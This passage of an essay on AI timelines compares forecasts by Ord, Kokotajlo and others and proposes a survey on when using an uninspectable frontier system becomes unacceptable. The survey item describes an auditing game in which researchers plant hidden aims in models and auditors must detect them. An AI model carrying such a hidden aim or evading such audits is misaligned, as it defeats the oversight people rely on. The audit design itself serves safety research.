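Ord's argument is convincing about a single event, but much of the table's spread comes from people forecasting different events. Someone who combines all the estimates into one broad distribution mistakes confusion about words for uncertainty about the world. They should choose the trigger first, then use a broad distribution for its date. Ord acknowledges that AGI is a vague term, comparing it to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can see clearly from the valley but can't say exactly when they have entered. A dispute over whether some system counts as AGI changes the window very little when there are twenty years to go, but with one year to go, it can determine whether the deadline has already passed.

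Forecasters also need to update a broad distribution when evidence arrives. Kokotajlo's figures in Ord's essay gave a 28% chance of AI matching top experts before the next American president takes office in January 2029. In November, his group gave chances between 35% and 65% of reaching much the same milestone before 2028. Anyone still using the older distribution is being complacent if METR's report justifies that change, but the older one was closer to the truth if Naam is right that AI does far worse on real work than these forecasts imply.

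Zvi's timelines are far shorter than Ord's, but he gives similar practical advice. He thinks a plan isn't good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

### A question that would ask for the window directly

Much of the guesswork in this comparison comes from borrowing the trigger from one person, the deadline from another and the readiness date from a third. A survey could get all three from the same person. It might read like this:

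> Researchers secretly plant a fault, such as a hidden aim, in some AI models and leave others alone. Auditors then examine the inside of each model. They pass if they find at least 90% of the faults and wrongly report faults in no more than 5% of the untouched models. (1) If nobody can pass this test on the world's most capable AI system, at which point, if any, would it first become unacceptable to keep using that system? (a) It acts on real computer systems without a person approving each step. (b) It does most of the research at a leading AI company. (c) It does every desk job better than top professionals. (d) It is far more capable than people at everything. (e) None of these. (2) Within how many years from today do you think there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that an AI system will reach that point, whether or not the public knows about it? You may answer "already" or "never".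 (3) Within how many years from today do you think there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that auditors will pass the test on one of the three most capable models in the world? (4. What is the chance that auditors pass the test before AI reaches the point you chose?) All four questions assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The second answer is the window. The survey should always report it together with the first answer, because it means little alone. Someone who chooses "none of these", as Neel Nanda might, skips the second and fourth questions but still gives the researchers information that no existing survey records.

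The fourth question is needed because nobody can work out its answer from the second and third without guessing how the two dates are related. Suppose respondents' medians are four and seven years, with the spreads used in the illustration. If their answers to the fourth question average about 29%, they are treating the dates as independent. If the average is nearer 22%, they think the dates tend to move together. One person's answer would be far too rough to show the difference, but a few hundred answers might.

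Naming a year has shifted the AI Impacts answers by as much as 17 years, so half the respondents should get a version that names years and asks for probabilities. The organisers should also report interpretability researchers and capability forecasters separately. Each group knows one half of the subject well, and comparing them would show whether interpretability researchers are more hopeful about their tools than outsiders are. The assumption at the end makes the answers comparable with those of the AI Futures Project, but it excludes the possibility that companies would slow down if they saw the tools were late. A second version without the assumption would show how much respondents are relying on such a slowdown.

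Asking how likely a catastrophe is if the auditors pass by 2030 could produce a misleading answer, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains. The question is about a conditional probability, but people want to know the tools' causal effect. If the tools are ready by 2030, that may be because AI progressed slowly or because companies were careful, and either would make a catastrophe less likely even if the tools did nothing. The survey would do better to ask respondents to picture the same world twice, once with the tools and once without.

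AI forecasters could answer all of this cheaply, and they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But they may be worse at these questions, because when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year before that article, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Repeating the survey every six months with the same respondents, whether people or AI, would soon show whether the deadline or the tools were moving faster.
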